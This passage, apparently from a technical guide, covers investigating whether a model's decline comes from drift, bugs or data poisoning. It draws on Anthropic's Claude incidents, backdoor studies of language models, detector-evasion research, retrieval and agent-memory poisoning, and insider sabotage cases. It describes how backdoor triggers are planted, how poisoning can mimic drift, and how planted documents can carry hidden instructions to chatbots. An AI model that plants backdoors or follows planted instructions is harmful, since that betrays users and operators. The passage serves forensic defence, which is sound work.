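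*REDNET-ML* (2026), which describes a system for predicting harmful algal blooms along the coast of Oman, shows how pooling data can dilute drift. The PSI ranged from 1.4 to 5.2 for individual plants but was only about 0.79 for the pooled data. That was still far above the usual alarm threshold, so the pooled check would have caught this drift, but it could have missed a milder change at one plant.

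In content moderation, the comments that change may be the ones that matter most. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *DriftGuard* that abuse aimed at particular groups can increase while the language of comments as a whole barely changes. Their system therefore has separate monitors for overall language, identity attacks, the model's uncertainty, predicted toxicity and missed toxic comments. Any monitor that exceeds its threshold triggers a model update. The monitor for missed comments worked in their experiments because the correct labels were available. On live traffic, it would have to rely on delayed reviews or other substitutes for those labels, as with the fraud model.

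Checking more groups also produces more false alarms. A company that tests 200 groups every day at a 5% false-alarm rate should expect ten alarms a day when nothing has changed. Ba uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms raised. During a single incident, checking whether the same group stands out again in the next week's data may be enough.

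The affected group is often a good clue to the cause. A change limited to one server suggests a configuration fault, and a change limited to one country may come from a public holiday or a local fraud scheme. If only one client's transactions changed, the investigator can start by asking whether the client updated its software.

### Anthropic's faults in 2025 and 2026

Three bugs degraded Claude in August and September 2025, in a well-documented case of decline without an attacker. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found the first reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

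The share of requests affected understated the share of users affected. The routing error peaked at 16% of requests to Sonnet 4, but about 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The second bug, which caused the stray Thai and Chinese characters, also put obvious syntax errors into code. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for four days and Sonnet 4 for nine. Anthropic confirmed the third, the compiler bug, on Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on two other models.

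Anthropic's engineers normally ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, and tried each release on a small group before deploying it more widely. Anthropic gives two main reasons why these checks failed. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so an evaluation of the final result may not show it. The evaluations were also noisy, which made a small decline hard to distinguish from chance.

The engineers could separate the causes more easily once they stopped looking for a single one. Each bug had its own symptoms and affected its own mix of models and platforms, and Anthropic says specific examples from users helped isolate them. The stray characters appeared on Anthropic's own service but not on Amazon's or Google's. This fits a server fault and would be hard to explain if someone had poisoned a model that all three platforms offered.

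The compiler bug took more work. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers had added a workaround for an earlier problem with dropped words. They removed it in August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause, and exposed a deeper bug that it had masked. They eventually reduced the bug to a short piece of code that ran correctly on ordinary processors but not on TPUs, the specialised chips Anthropic used for some of its traffic. As in a replay comparison, the code stayed the same and only the hardware differed. Rollbacks removed the second and third bugs between 2 and 12 September. The routing error needed a new fix, which reached the last platform on 18 September. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions, and said it would run quality checks continuously on live systems.

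Claude Code's decline in 2026 was again hard to diagnose, although the model had not changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* dates the first of the three product changes to 4 March, when engineers lowered the default amount of reasoning. From 26 March, a bug repeatedly erased the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour. On 16 April, engineers added an instruction to write less. Each change affected different users on a different schedule. An unrelated change to the display hid the bug in most sessions, and the engineers took more than a week to find the bug. They identified the harmful instruction by removing lines from the system prompt and measuring each line's effect with a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop that the tests before release had missed.

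InfoQ adds that Anthropic's employees were using different builds from its customers, so their experience was a poor guide to what customers saw. A user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 of her stored session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing code to editing first. The symptoms she described resembled the faults Anthropic later confirmed, though it did not verify all of her claims. Her records were good evidence that the behaviour had changed, but only Anthropic had the release history that could explain why. No attacker caused the decline, though it was unexplained at first and about six weeks passed between the first complaints and the last fix.

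## Checking whether data was poisoned

When no ordinary cause fits, or when a replay comparison shows that retraining damaged the model, the investigator has to examine the data. The aim is to identify a particular group of records, show that it caused the change, and look for signs that someone put it there on purpose. The investigator has to show cause because strange records may have had no effect on the model, and has to look for signs of intent because honest mistakes also damage models.

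### Signals that favour poisoning over drift

| Signal | Why it suggests poisoning | Innocent cause that looks the same | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change begins at a data refresh | Altered training records have no effect until a model learns from them | The refresh also brought new code, a new supplier or a new season | Retrain with one change at a time |
| Only one class, product or phrase suffers | An attacker usually wants one particular error | The model has few training examples of a rare category | See whether equally rare categories got worse |
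| Suspect records come from few sources | An attacker controls a limited number of accounts | One contractor is careless, or one client is large | Check the same source's other records: carelessness usually shows there too |
| Labels contradict near-identical examples | Someone may have changed the labels | Concept drift, or new labelling instructions | Compare only records from the same weeks and under the same instructions |
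| The errors benefit someone | The attacker had a motive | Every missed fraud benefits a criminal | See whether the beneficiary's preparations began before the errors did |

The criminal ring in the payments company case would produce only some of these signals. Its purchases reach the model during retraining, come from a limited set of accounts, and cause errors that benefit the ring. But nothing contradicts their labels, because nobody disputed the purchases.

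Several weak signals can add up to a strong case, but only if they are independent. Suppose poisoning explains one in a hundred alerts like this one, and a signal appears in 80% of poisoning cases and 20% of the others. Seeing that signal multiplies the odds of poisoning by four, which raises the probability from 1% to about 4%. Three independent signals of this strength would raise it to 39%. But a careless contractor who starts work just before a retraining can cause the sudden onset, the concentration in one source and the contradictory labels all at once. In that case, the investigator should count the three signals as one.

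### Checking labels against similar records

A label-consistency check flags records whose labels differ from those of similar records. Engineers first turn each record into a list of numbers, scaled so that a difference of €50 doesn't outweigh a difference of 12 hours. For text, they use an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then find the ten nearest neighbours of each record and flag the record if most of them have a different label. Finally, a person compares the flagged records with evidence from outside the training data, such as the bank's dispute files.

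Another version splits the data into five parts, trains a model on four and predicts the labels of the fifth, then repeats this for each part. It flags records whose labels differ from a confident prediction. Both versions need the records and labels but not the deployed model's weights.

Accidental errors can far outnumber poisoned labels in the results. If 0.5% of the company's 12 million labels are wrong by accident, a perfect check will return all 60,000 of them. If an attacker had changed another 3,000 labels, those would make up less than 5% of the list. Reviewers should therefore group the flagged records by source, date and type of purchase before reading any, because an attacker's changes tend to be more concentrated than accidental errors.

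The check would miss the ring's purchases, because their labels are correct. It can also miss false labels if an attacker adds so many near-copies of a record that its nearest neighbours all have the same false label. Engineers can counter this by taking the neighbours only from other accounts or from a trusted test set.

### Looking inside the model

A neural network calculates intermediate numbers, called activations, on the way to an answer. Two purchases may both get the answer "genuine" for different reasons, one because it resembles normal shopping and the other because it contains an attacker's trigger. Activation clustering looks for this difference in five steps:

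1. Run every training record through the trained model and save the activations from the last layer before the answer.
2. Separate the records by label, so that "genuine" purchases are compared only with each other.
3. Compress the activations to a few dimensions, because distances are hard to interpret when there are hundreds.
4. Divide each label's records into two clusters.
5. Examine any cluster that is unusually small or clearly separate from the other.

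Engineers can then retrain the model without the suspect cluster and run the new model on the removed records. If it classifies most of them as fraud, the old model's "genuine" classification depended on having been trained on them.

This method needs the model's weights, the training records and their labels, so a customer of a hosted model can't use it. The method always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so the split may only reflect an ordinary difference, such as that between supermarket purchases and hotel bookings. A few hundred poisoned records among millions may not form a separate cluster. Text generators are harder to check because their training documents usually have no class labels to sort by.

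Spectral signatures use the same activations but give each record a score. For one label, engineers calculate the average activation vector μ and subtract it from each record's vector h. They then find the direction v in which the results vary most. The score of a record is

score = ((h − μ) · v)²

which is large for records that lie far from the average in that direction. If poisoned records share a trigger, they may all be displaced the same way and get the highest scores. Engineers inspect or remove the top scorers and retrain.

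The method works only if poisoned records make up a large enough share of the data. If they are a share ε of one label's records and lie a distance d from the clean average, they add about ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance in that direction. For this to match the clean records' largest variance in any direction, σ², d must be about 4.6σ when 5% of the records are poisoned. At 0.025%, the ring's share of the training set, d must be about 63σ, which is implausible for purchases designed to look ordinary. The investigator can improve the odds by searching a smaller set of records. If the ring's 3,000 purchases are among 30,000 from recently opened accounts, their share is 10% and the required distance falls to about 3.3σ.

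### Testing suspicious inputs

Investigators can also test live inputs for a backdoor instead of searching the training records for poison. Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024) did this in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, using models that classify network traffic as harmless or malicious. They assumed that an attacker had already planted a backdoor that made malicious traffic pass as harmless. They replaced more and more of an input's most influential features with values from malicious traffic in the training data, and measured how much the model's raw score changed. If the replacement damages the trigger, the model's classification should suddenly change.

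In one test with 100 features replaced, the scores of inputs containing the trigger changed by about 225%. Scores changed by about 150% for Gmail traffic, which the researchers had left out of training to represent drift, and by 25% to 75% for familiar traffic. DUBIOUS, an existing detector designed only for backdoors, caught 96% of the poisoned inputs but had an overall error rate of 32%, mostly from false alarms. Its error rate rose to 72% on the Gmail traffic.

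The new method worked best with a threshold of 140% to 160%, which would probably also flag much of the drifting Gmail traffic. Yudin and colleagues evaluated only network models in which the trigger worked more than 75% of the time, so the results may not apply to weaker backdoors. They describe the findings as preliminary. The payments company can use the method to choose which approved purchases to investigate first.

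### The removal test

The removal test checks whether a suspect batch of records caused the model's behaviour. Engineers retrain the model without the batch, keeping the code and settings the same, and measure the error that started the investigation. They then repeat this several times, removing a random batch of the same size instead, because removing any data changes a model slightly, and so does the randomness in training.

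Suppose the payments company has 200 confirmed frauds that match the ring's pattern, and its current model misses 60% of them. A model trained without the 3,000 suspect purchases misses 15%. Nineteen other models, each trained without a different random batch of 3,000 purchases, miss between 57% and 63%. If the suspect batch were no different from the random ones, removing it would have the largest effect of the 20 only one time in 20. The gap between 15% and 57% makes chance an even less likely explanation.

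The random batches should have the same mix of dates and labels as the suspect one. Otherwise, the test may show only that December data matter more than June data. A few comparison batches should be natural groups, such as 3,000 purchases at one supermarket chain, because removing similar records often affects a model more than removing scattered ones.

A positive result shows that the batch caused the errors, but not that anyone intended them. A negative result is weaker evidence, because other poisoned records may remain in the data, or the model may have started from an older version that already contained a backdoor. A company can retrain a small fraud model 20 times, but repeating the initial training of a large language model is usually too expensive, so its operator may be able to test only the later, smaller rounds of training.

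### How few poisoned documents can be enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) was the largest study of poisoning in pretraining when Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published it in October 2025. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained the trigger `<SUDO>` followed by gibberish. They wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in a prompt and behave normally otherwise.

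The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents, but didn't work reliably in any with 100. At the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the generated text was, by more than 200. An increase of 50 already meant noticeably worse text. The largest models had learned from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

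The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The researchers taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

The study tested a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, and Anthropic cautions that it's unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues also report in an appendix that their pretraining backdoors did not survive later training, so the study did not show that 250 web pages can compromise a finished chatbot. It also tested only language models, so the payments company can't use 250 as a threshold for its fraud model.

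Still, the results are a reason to take suspect data seriously even when it is a tiny percentage of the total. A random audit would almost certainly miss it. If documents average 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), the largest model's training set contains about 260 million documents. An auditor who reads 10,000 of them has about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. A 95% chance would require reading about 3.1 million, and the auditor would still have to recognise a poisoned document. It is more efficient to search the whole collection for rare phrases that are always followed by the same kind of text, and to count suspicious records per source.

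The results also mean that the removal test can be misleading. If an attacker planted 500 documents and the investigator finds and removes half, the remaining 250 could be enough to keep the backdoor working. The investigator could then wrongly conclude that the removed documents were harmless.

### Whether a backdoor survives later training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues found that some pretraining backdoors survive later training on clean data. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on text with 0.1% poisoned content, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. For 92.7% of requests containing a certain kind of ordinary file path, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. The figure was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters.

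Tests on clean inputs did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model, and they never produced the malicious command on a separate set of ordinary requests. Many of the poisoned documents were ordinary prose, so a filter for odd formatting or strange characters would probably miss them. Hu and colleagues think checking an agent's commands before they run is more practical.

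The attack was much weaker with only 2,500 poisoned documents. In a single training run with the rare trigger, the agent produced the command for 1.4% of requests. The 2025 study used a tenth as many documents and had a far stronger effect, so 250 is not a universal threshold. The number needed probably depends on the behaviour, the trigger and the later training.

Later training can also disable a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted one during fine-tuning and then trained the models on clean examples of preferred and rejected answers. Models of three sizes stopped responding to the trigger. An investigator therefore has to test the finished model to find out whether the backdoor still works.

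That test is difficult if the trigger is unknown. Souly and colleagues describe five kinds of defence: looking for unusual inputs, trying to reconstruct the trigger, altering inputs so the trigger fails, retraining or pruning the model, and comparing its internal patterns with those of known clean and backdoored models. They note that real data contain many harmless oddities, which cause false alarms, and that retraining on clean examples can fail on large models. Finding no backdoor with these methods doesn't prove there is none.

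### Poisoning that imitates drift

An attacker can also add records slowly so that the change looks like ordinary drift. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) were early to study this problem, in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*. They pointed out that existing drift detectors were designed as if every change in the data reflected a real change in the world. The detectors measured how far the data had moved but didn't examine what the new records contained.

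Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish two kinds of attack. In instance-based poisoning, the attacker inserts isolated bad records, such as purchases with false labels. These don't set off a drift alarm, but they can slow or exaggerate the model's response to real drift. In concept-based poisoning, the records form a consistent pattern that looks like new customer behaviour. Outlier filters miss them, and they can trigger a false alarm that makes the system retrain on the attacker's data. The ring's purchases are closer to concept-based poisoning.

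Korycki and Krawczyk proposed a detector that learns to reconstruct recent data and treats a rising reconstruction error as drift, with adjustments that limit the influence of corrupted records. They also suggested that real drift becomes steadily more common in the data, while attacks tend to come in bursts and affect a small share of records. This difference may help detect a crude attack, but a patient attacker can avoid bursts by adding a few records every week.

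Investigators are more likely to catch gradual poisoning if they compare the model with a fixed earlier version. Suppose the company accepts a retrained model if its accuracy is no more than half a point below its predecessor's. A model that loses 0.4 points at each monthly retraining will pass every time, and after a year its accuracy will have fallen from 94% to 89.2%. Comparing each new version with the model from a year ago would reveal the decline.

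Concept drift can also lower accuracy on old test cases, because the correct answers have changed, so the trusted test set needs recent cases too. A model that has adapted to real drift should do better than the old one on recent cases, even if it does worse on old ones. If it does worse on both, the new training data may be bad. Engineers can also train one model on data from all customers and another on data from only long-standing ones. If the new behaviour appears only in the first model, they should examine the new accounts.

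### Why drift alarms are poor evidence of poisoning

Two studies from 2026 tested how drift detectors respond to poisoned data. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (August 2026), Yang, Lie and Papernot attacked a malware classifier paired with a drift detector. They tested two detectors, CADE and Transcendent, on a collection of Windows files and a collection of Android apps. In most experiments, an analyst inspected the 500 files the detector ranked as most drifted. To succeed, the attacker had to get a malicious file past the classifier and keep it out of those 500.

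The attacker knew 10% of the original training data and could add only harmless, correctly labelled files that contained a trigger. Over 30 runs, this fooled the classifier alone in an average of about 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the trigger's size and the model used to design it. With the largest trigger, as few as 100 poisoned Windows files gave a success rate of at least 87%. But when the detector used an autoencoder, a network that compresses each file and then tries to reconstruct it, adding more poison could make an attack on both the classifier and the detector less successful. The autoencoder had to distinguish between many similar poisoned files, which moved files with the trigger away from the centre of the harmless group and made them look more like drift. In one setup, raising the number of poisoned files from 100 to 1,000 increased their average distance from the centre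 from 1.15 to 2.33, but in a larger autoencoder the distance hardly changed.

A small attack may therefore be harder for a drift detector to catch than a large one. The detector can even help the attacker, because in this design the most drifted files went into the next training set. Yang and colleagues retrained the models only once and added only poisoned files, so their results don't show what happens if an attacker adds a few files each month.

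The October study, *Online AutoML*, tested whether drift alarms coincided with poisoned records. It used one dataset of traffic from connected devices and five classifiers that update with every new record. The researchers either changed labels at random or added noise of up to 10% of each feature's range, and they varied the share of poisoned training records from none to all. In the label-changing experiments, no alarm from the EDDM detector coincided with a poisoned record. With noise in 40% of records, one classifier produced 24 alarms, and only one coincided with a poisoned record.

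Alarms were also common on clean data. Three of the five classifiers produced 13 alarms each, and a fourth produced two in one run and 13 in another.

On clean data, the three classifiers with 13 alarms scored the same as a program that gives every record the most common label, so their alarms may be a poor guide to how a useful model would behave. The study also reports no overlap even when the attack had changed every training label, so it is unclear what its overlap measure captures. Still, neither study supports treating an alarm as a sign of poisoning, or no alarm as a sign of clean data.

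### Poisoned documents and agent memory

False documents in a chatbot's retrieval store take effect without retraining. So do false entries in an agent's memory, the notes it saves from earlier tasks and reads later. Both are often easier to test than poisoned training data, because investigators can remove a document or note and rerun the same request within minutes.

Suppose the payments company's support chatbot starts giving customers the wrong telephone number for refunds. The investigator first uses the retrieval log to find which documents the chatbot received before each wrong answer. If one document appears every time, the investigator works on a copy of the document store and asks the same question 20 times with that document and 20 times without it, since the chatbot's answers vary. If the wrong number appears 19 times with the document and never without it, the document is almost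 certainly the cause. Removing other documents, one at a time, should make little difference.

Again, the result shows the cause but not the intent. An employee may have uploaded an old policy, or two versions of a page may have been merged badly. Rebuilding the search index with different software can also bring an outdated document to the top of the results, even if nobody has edited it. Comparing the store with an earlier copy shows whether the document's text changed or only its ranking.

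A planted document may appear in the results for an unusually wide range of questions because its author filled it with common search terms. It may also contain instructions to the chatbot, sometimes in text that people can't see on the page. A general help page will also match many questions, and legitimate manuals contain instructions too, so a reviewer has to read the document.

For an agent, investigators can run the same task with its full memory, with an empty memory, and with each session's notes removed in turn. If the behaviour disappears when they remove one session's notes, they should read that session to find the source of the notes. A web page or email that the agent read during the session may have supplied the false information. The agent may also have copied that information into later notes or summaries. If it did, removing the original note alone won't change its behaviour,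 so investigators should search the rest of the memory for the same claim before ruling out a session.

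## Tracing suspect records to their source and judging intent

After a removal test has shown which records damaged a model, the investigator still has to find out how they got into the data and whether anyone meant harm. Statistical tests help little with either question. The investigator can trace the records' route through provenance (the record of where data came from, who changed it and when) and access logs. Judging intent also requires talking to people and reading what they wrote at the time.

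An investigation can answer some of these questions but not others. The payments company might prove that the ring's 3,000 purchases trained its model to miss fraud, and identify the accounts behind them, but be unable to show that the account holders planned it. Or it might find that someone broke into the labelling database and changed records, but that the changes had no effect on the model.

### From a bad output back to the records

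The removal test needs a suspect batch to remove. Traceback methods start instead from a known bad output, such as a confirmed fraud that the model approved, and search the training data for the records responsible. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues developed an early version in *Poison Forensics* (2022), for neural networks that classify images or malware. It works in four steps:

1. For each training record, calculate the gradient, which is the direction in which that record pushes the model's weights during training.
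2. Group records that push the weights in similar directions.
3. Make the model "unlearn" one group, using a short round of extra training that approximates retraining without it.
4. If the model is still at least as confident in the bad output, discard the group as innocent. Divide the remaining records into new groups and repeat until no more can be discarded.

The method compares the model's confidence as well as its answer, because removing only some of the poisoned records may leave the answer wrong but should lower the model's confidence in it.

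Across six kinds of poisoning attack, the method found at least 96.8% of the poisoned records, and at least 98.4% of the records it flagged were poisoned. At those rates, a search for the ring's 3,000 purchases would miss about 96 and wrongly flag about 47. The payments company would probably do worse, because the ring designed its purchases to resemble ordinary ones. The company would also need the model's weights, the exact training set and a gradient for each of 12 million records. Models also make ordinary mistakes, so tracing a single bad output may lead only to unusual but honest purchases.

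For large language models, researchers more often estimate the influence of each training document on a given output:

influence = g(output) · H⁻¹ g(document)

Here g is the direction of weight change that makes the output, or the document, more probable. H describes how sharply the training error curves around the current weights. A large positive result means training on the document made the output more likely.

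The main obstacle is the storage and computation required. One gradient for a model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so storing gradients for a million documents would take 14 petabytes. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters by approximating H and calculating gradients only for a shortlist of documents. This approach can't find a document that isn't on the shortlist. The formula also estimates the effect of one document at a time, so if the attacker planted more documents than the attack needed, each may get a low score. Investigators should treat the ranking as a list of leads and confirm them with a removal test.

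Gradient methods don't work for chatbots that search a document store, because the operator often rents both the language model and the search model and can't see their weights, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. The paper's method, RAGForensics, starts when a user reports a wrong answer. It retrieves the K documents that best match the user's question, where K is the number the chatbot normally reads. A language model then judges whether each document leads to the wrong answer. The system sets aside the documents labeled as poisoned, retrieves K more from the rest of the store, and repeats the process until it has found K harmless ones.

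If the support chatbot reads five documents and three of them contain the false refund number, the first round removes those three and the second brings in three replacements. This avoids reading the whole store, which may hold millions of texts. Zhang and colleagues report that the method worked against three attacks on three datasets and withstood two attacks designed to defeat it.

The label "poisoned" is stronger than the evidence for it. The judging model is instructed to ignore its background knowledge and consider whether a document contributes to the wrong answer, so an outdated refund policy would count just as much as a planted one. Zhang and colleagues do allow for wrong answers that come from the language model's own training rather than from a bad document, and say their system can recognise them.

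*UTrace* (2024) addresses traceback when several parties train a model together without showing each other their data. In that setting, an investigator may be able to identify the contributor but not read the records.

### From the record to the person who wrote it

Suppose a traceback leads to 400 gift-card purchases that are labeled genuine in the training set but recorded as fraudulent in the bank's dispute files. The investigator can follow the labels back one step at a time.

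Comparing dataset versions shows that the labels were correct on 3 November and wrong on 10 November. The import history shows that a single job changed all 400 on the night of 7 November, using an access key issued to a labelling contractor. The contractor's login records show which reviewer's account submitted the batch, from which device and at what time. The approval record shows that a supervisor at the payments company accepted the batch four seconds after it arrived, too soon for anyone to have read it. The contract shows that the contractor had passed the work to another firm.

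Tracing a record to its source can fail at several points. If ten reviewers share one key, the investigator can trace the record only to the group. If a nightly job imported the record under its own account, the investigator has to find out who supplied the file. Even a complete trace identifies only an account or a device, which someone other than its owner may have been using.

| Route | Findings that suggest it | How it can mislead |
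|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | A login from an unfamiliar device or country, a newly created key, or edits outside any scheduled job | An employee travelling with a new laptop leaves similar records |
| Insider | Edits from an employee's usual device, with valid permissions but no task that required them | An intruder may have taken over the device |
| Compromised supplier | The records were already altered on arrival, and other customers received the same ones | The supplier may have made an honest mistake |
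| Open-web manipulation | A public page changed shortly before the company collected it, perhaps after its domain was sold | Website owners rewrite pages for many reasons |
| Ordinary customer channel | The records are real transactions from new accounts that share devices or payment details | Families and small firms also share cards and devices |

The criminal ring made its purchases through the ordinary customer channel. A search for a break-in would find nothing, because the payments company's systems recorded the purchases as designed.

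Provenance records are good evidence of a file's history, but not of whether its contents are accurate. A supplier's digital signature shows that the file came from the supplier and hasn't changed since it was signed, but the signature will still be valid if an intruder altered the data before signing. Provenance can also matter in copyright cases. China's Supreme People's Court told lower courts in September 2026 that AI developers who deny copyright infringement must produce their training data sources and training records, according to National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First National Judicial Rules on AI Disputes*.

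### Evidence for and against intent

A careless contractor and a corrupt one can produce identical records. A reviewer might label the 400 purchases genuine because the instructions said to treat every closed dispute that way, or because the ring paid him. Most of the evidence that distinguishes the two cases is outside the dataset.

A repeated error is little evidence of intent unless it continues after a correction. A reviewer who misread the instructions would make the same mistake every time, but should stop once someone explains it. If all the reviewers who had the same instructions labelled closed disputes as genuine, the instructions are probably at fault.

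A selective pattern of errors can be stronger evidence of intent. If the reviewer marked 90% of disputed purchases as genuine at three shops but only 2% elsewhere, carelessness is a poor explanation. The investigator should still check how the work was distributed, since the purchases from those three shops may have come with different instructions or arrived on a day when the reviewer was rushing.

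Concealment is often the strongest evidence of intent, particularly deleted logs, restored file dates or the use of a colleague's account. A false explanation is weaker evidence, because people also lie to hide an embarrassing mistake. The investigator should rule out automatic log deletion and backup software that resets file dates.

Someone who benefits from the changed records has a motive, but that doesn't show that they acted on it. The company needs a link between that person and whoever changed the records, such as a payment or a message. Someone who adds records just after the quality check and just before retraining may have known the schedule, but most of the people who work on the system also know it.

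Prosecutors used this kind of evidence in a Chinese criminal case, although it involved deleted data, not poisoning. 星島頭條's *AI算法工程師做內鬼 17小時清空公司AI遊戲89TB數據* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, describes an engineer in Beijing who erased 89 terabytes of another department's files, including training material and models. He said he thought the data was useless. But he had acknowledged notices that his department was losing access to those servers, and he logged in a month later with his old password. Prosecutors also found that he had promised an acquaintance use of the company's computing power. More than a month after the deletion, he wrote to the acquaintance that he would dare to do it again.

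Prosecutors concluded that he had deleted the files to make room for the acquaintance's model. The court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and an appeal court upheld the judgment. By the prosecutors' account, he had no particular wish to hurt his employer. An investigator's report should therefore keep "deliberate and unauthorised" separate from "malicious", because the evidence may support only the former.

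### The ByteDance case

In October 2024, messages in Chinese chat groups claimed that an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, had sabotaged its AI training. According to ChinaTalk's *ByteDance Intern Suxtnets 8000 GPUs*, the messages alleged that the code used had spread to more than 8,000 chips and that losses might exceed tens of millions of dollars.

ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August who "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of one research project, Futurism reported. It denied any effect on its commercial projects or large models. It also said the figures for chips and losses were seriously exaggerated, according to am730's *字節跳動實習生涉「模型投毒」被炒 創業估值兩億美元*. An internal notice that November said the intern had attacked training tasks in June and July by writing and altering code, because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources.

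ByteDance then sued the intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, according to Wang and Jin's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*. 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) reports that the court of first instance awarded 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected both the 8 million yuan claim and the apology. It also reports that Tian forfeited his intern wages. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals those wages plus some of ByteDance's legal costs, so it isn't clear whether the forfeited pay is a separate penalty.

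ByteDance appealed. In mid-October 2026, the appeal was still pending and the first judgment had not been published, according to 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), a Chinese article comparing the competing accounts. Tian had just given his version in a podcast, and former colleagues had responded with a long public statement.

| | Tian, 2026 | ByteDance, 2024 | Former colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
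| Period | About five times in ten days | June to July | March to July |
| Target | One intern's programs | Training tasks of a research project | Two projects |
| Method | Stopping or stalling programs by hand, with a script GPT wrote for him | Writing and altering code | Altering shared training software and the weights of a supporting model |
| Motive | To stop an intern who was taking colleagues' computing power | Discontent over the allocation of resources | A shortage of computing power for his own project |

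Tian admits that he interfered on purpose, but the scale of the interference isn't well established. The colleagues who signed the statement include lead contributors to the projects they say he damaged. They have first-hand knowledge, but they are also parties to the dispute, and no court is known to have accepted their allegations. In 2024, ChinaTalk quoted people who said they were his colleagues and described two months of attacks. The signatories of the newer statement allege nearly five months. They may have connected earlier failures to him since then, but outsiders can't check this.

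The evidence of concealment is also disputed. The colleagues say Tian disguised the sabotage as random faults, restored the dates of altered files, and sat in on their meetings to find the cause. 虎嗅网's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫* (2026), a commentary hostile to Tian, cites a widely shared 2024 screenshot in which he appeared to blame someone else for the altered code. In the podcast, he said he had never shifted the blame or denied what he did. If the screenshot is genuine, it damages his credibility but doesn't prove the wider sabotage.

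His motive is also unclear. Two outlets relayed the same news agency's reporting in October 2026 but gave conflicting motives. 聯合新聞網's *因「嚴重違規」遭解僱…字節跳動前實習生設實驗室 獲注資3000萬美元* reported that he shut down another intern's project to free computing power for other researchers. am730 reported that he wanted the computing power for himself because he thought his own project was more valuable.

The colleagues' account of how they caught Tian is a good example of tracing a change to a person. By then, they say, the training of a video model called Goku could hardly run for two or three hours without failing, and teams in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle were monitoring it in shifts. On 30 July 2024 a team member noticed odd code on one machine, and the login records showed that only the machine's owner and Tian had used it. Tian said he had wanted to study the code, and with no other direct evidence the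 team took it no further that day. The next day a colleague found a collection of suspicious scripts in Tian's personal directory, and the team compared them with the failures of the previous months.

The login alone could have been innocent, but the scripts made that much harder to believe. If the colleagues are right about the meetings, Tian also knew what they were checking and adapted his code to it. An investigator who suspects an insider should therefore keep the findings within a small group and have someone outside the affected team copy the logs.

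ByteDance's findings describe interference with the software or machines that run the training, not with the data, although Chinese media call the case "poisoning". In a case like this, the training records could be intact, so every dataset hash would match and a label check would find nothing. The evidence would be in code versions, copies of the software environment and login records. A replay comparison could still show that the new model was worse, and retraining on the same data with clean software would show whether the altered software was the cause.

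One allegation comes closer to poisoning. The colleagues say Tian added noise to the weights of a language model that another project, LlamaGen, used to turn text into numbers for its image generator. If so, the generator would have learned from corrupted numbers even though the original text and images were unchanged.

### When the cause remains unknown

"Cause unknown" is the right finding if two or more explanations still fit the evidence and the records that could separate them don't exist or would cost too much to recover. It is the wrong finding if nobody has yet looked at the access logs. It also shouldn't cover the whole case when only part of it is uncertain. For the 400 gift-card purchases, the company might write:

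*Effect: the altered labels caused the model to miss fraud; removal test positive. Route: one import job on 7 November, using a key that ten reviewers shared. Person: unknown. Intent: unknown; misread instructions and deliberate relabelling both fit.*

The entry should also list the explanations the team ruled out, with the evidence against each, and any gaps in the records. It should say what new evidence would reopen the case, such as similar changes by the same contractor, and name someone to review it on a set date. It should avoid terms like "suspicious" or "probably malicious" unless it explains the reason for using them, because a later reader may mistake them for findings.

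Filing such cases under drift because drift is common would distort later investigations. If a company has had 100 alerts, of which one was poisoning and nine had no known cause, the true share of poisoning could be anywhere from 1% to 10%. Recording the nine as drift would make it look like 1%, and the next investigator might start with too low an estimate.

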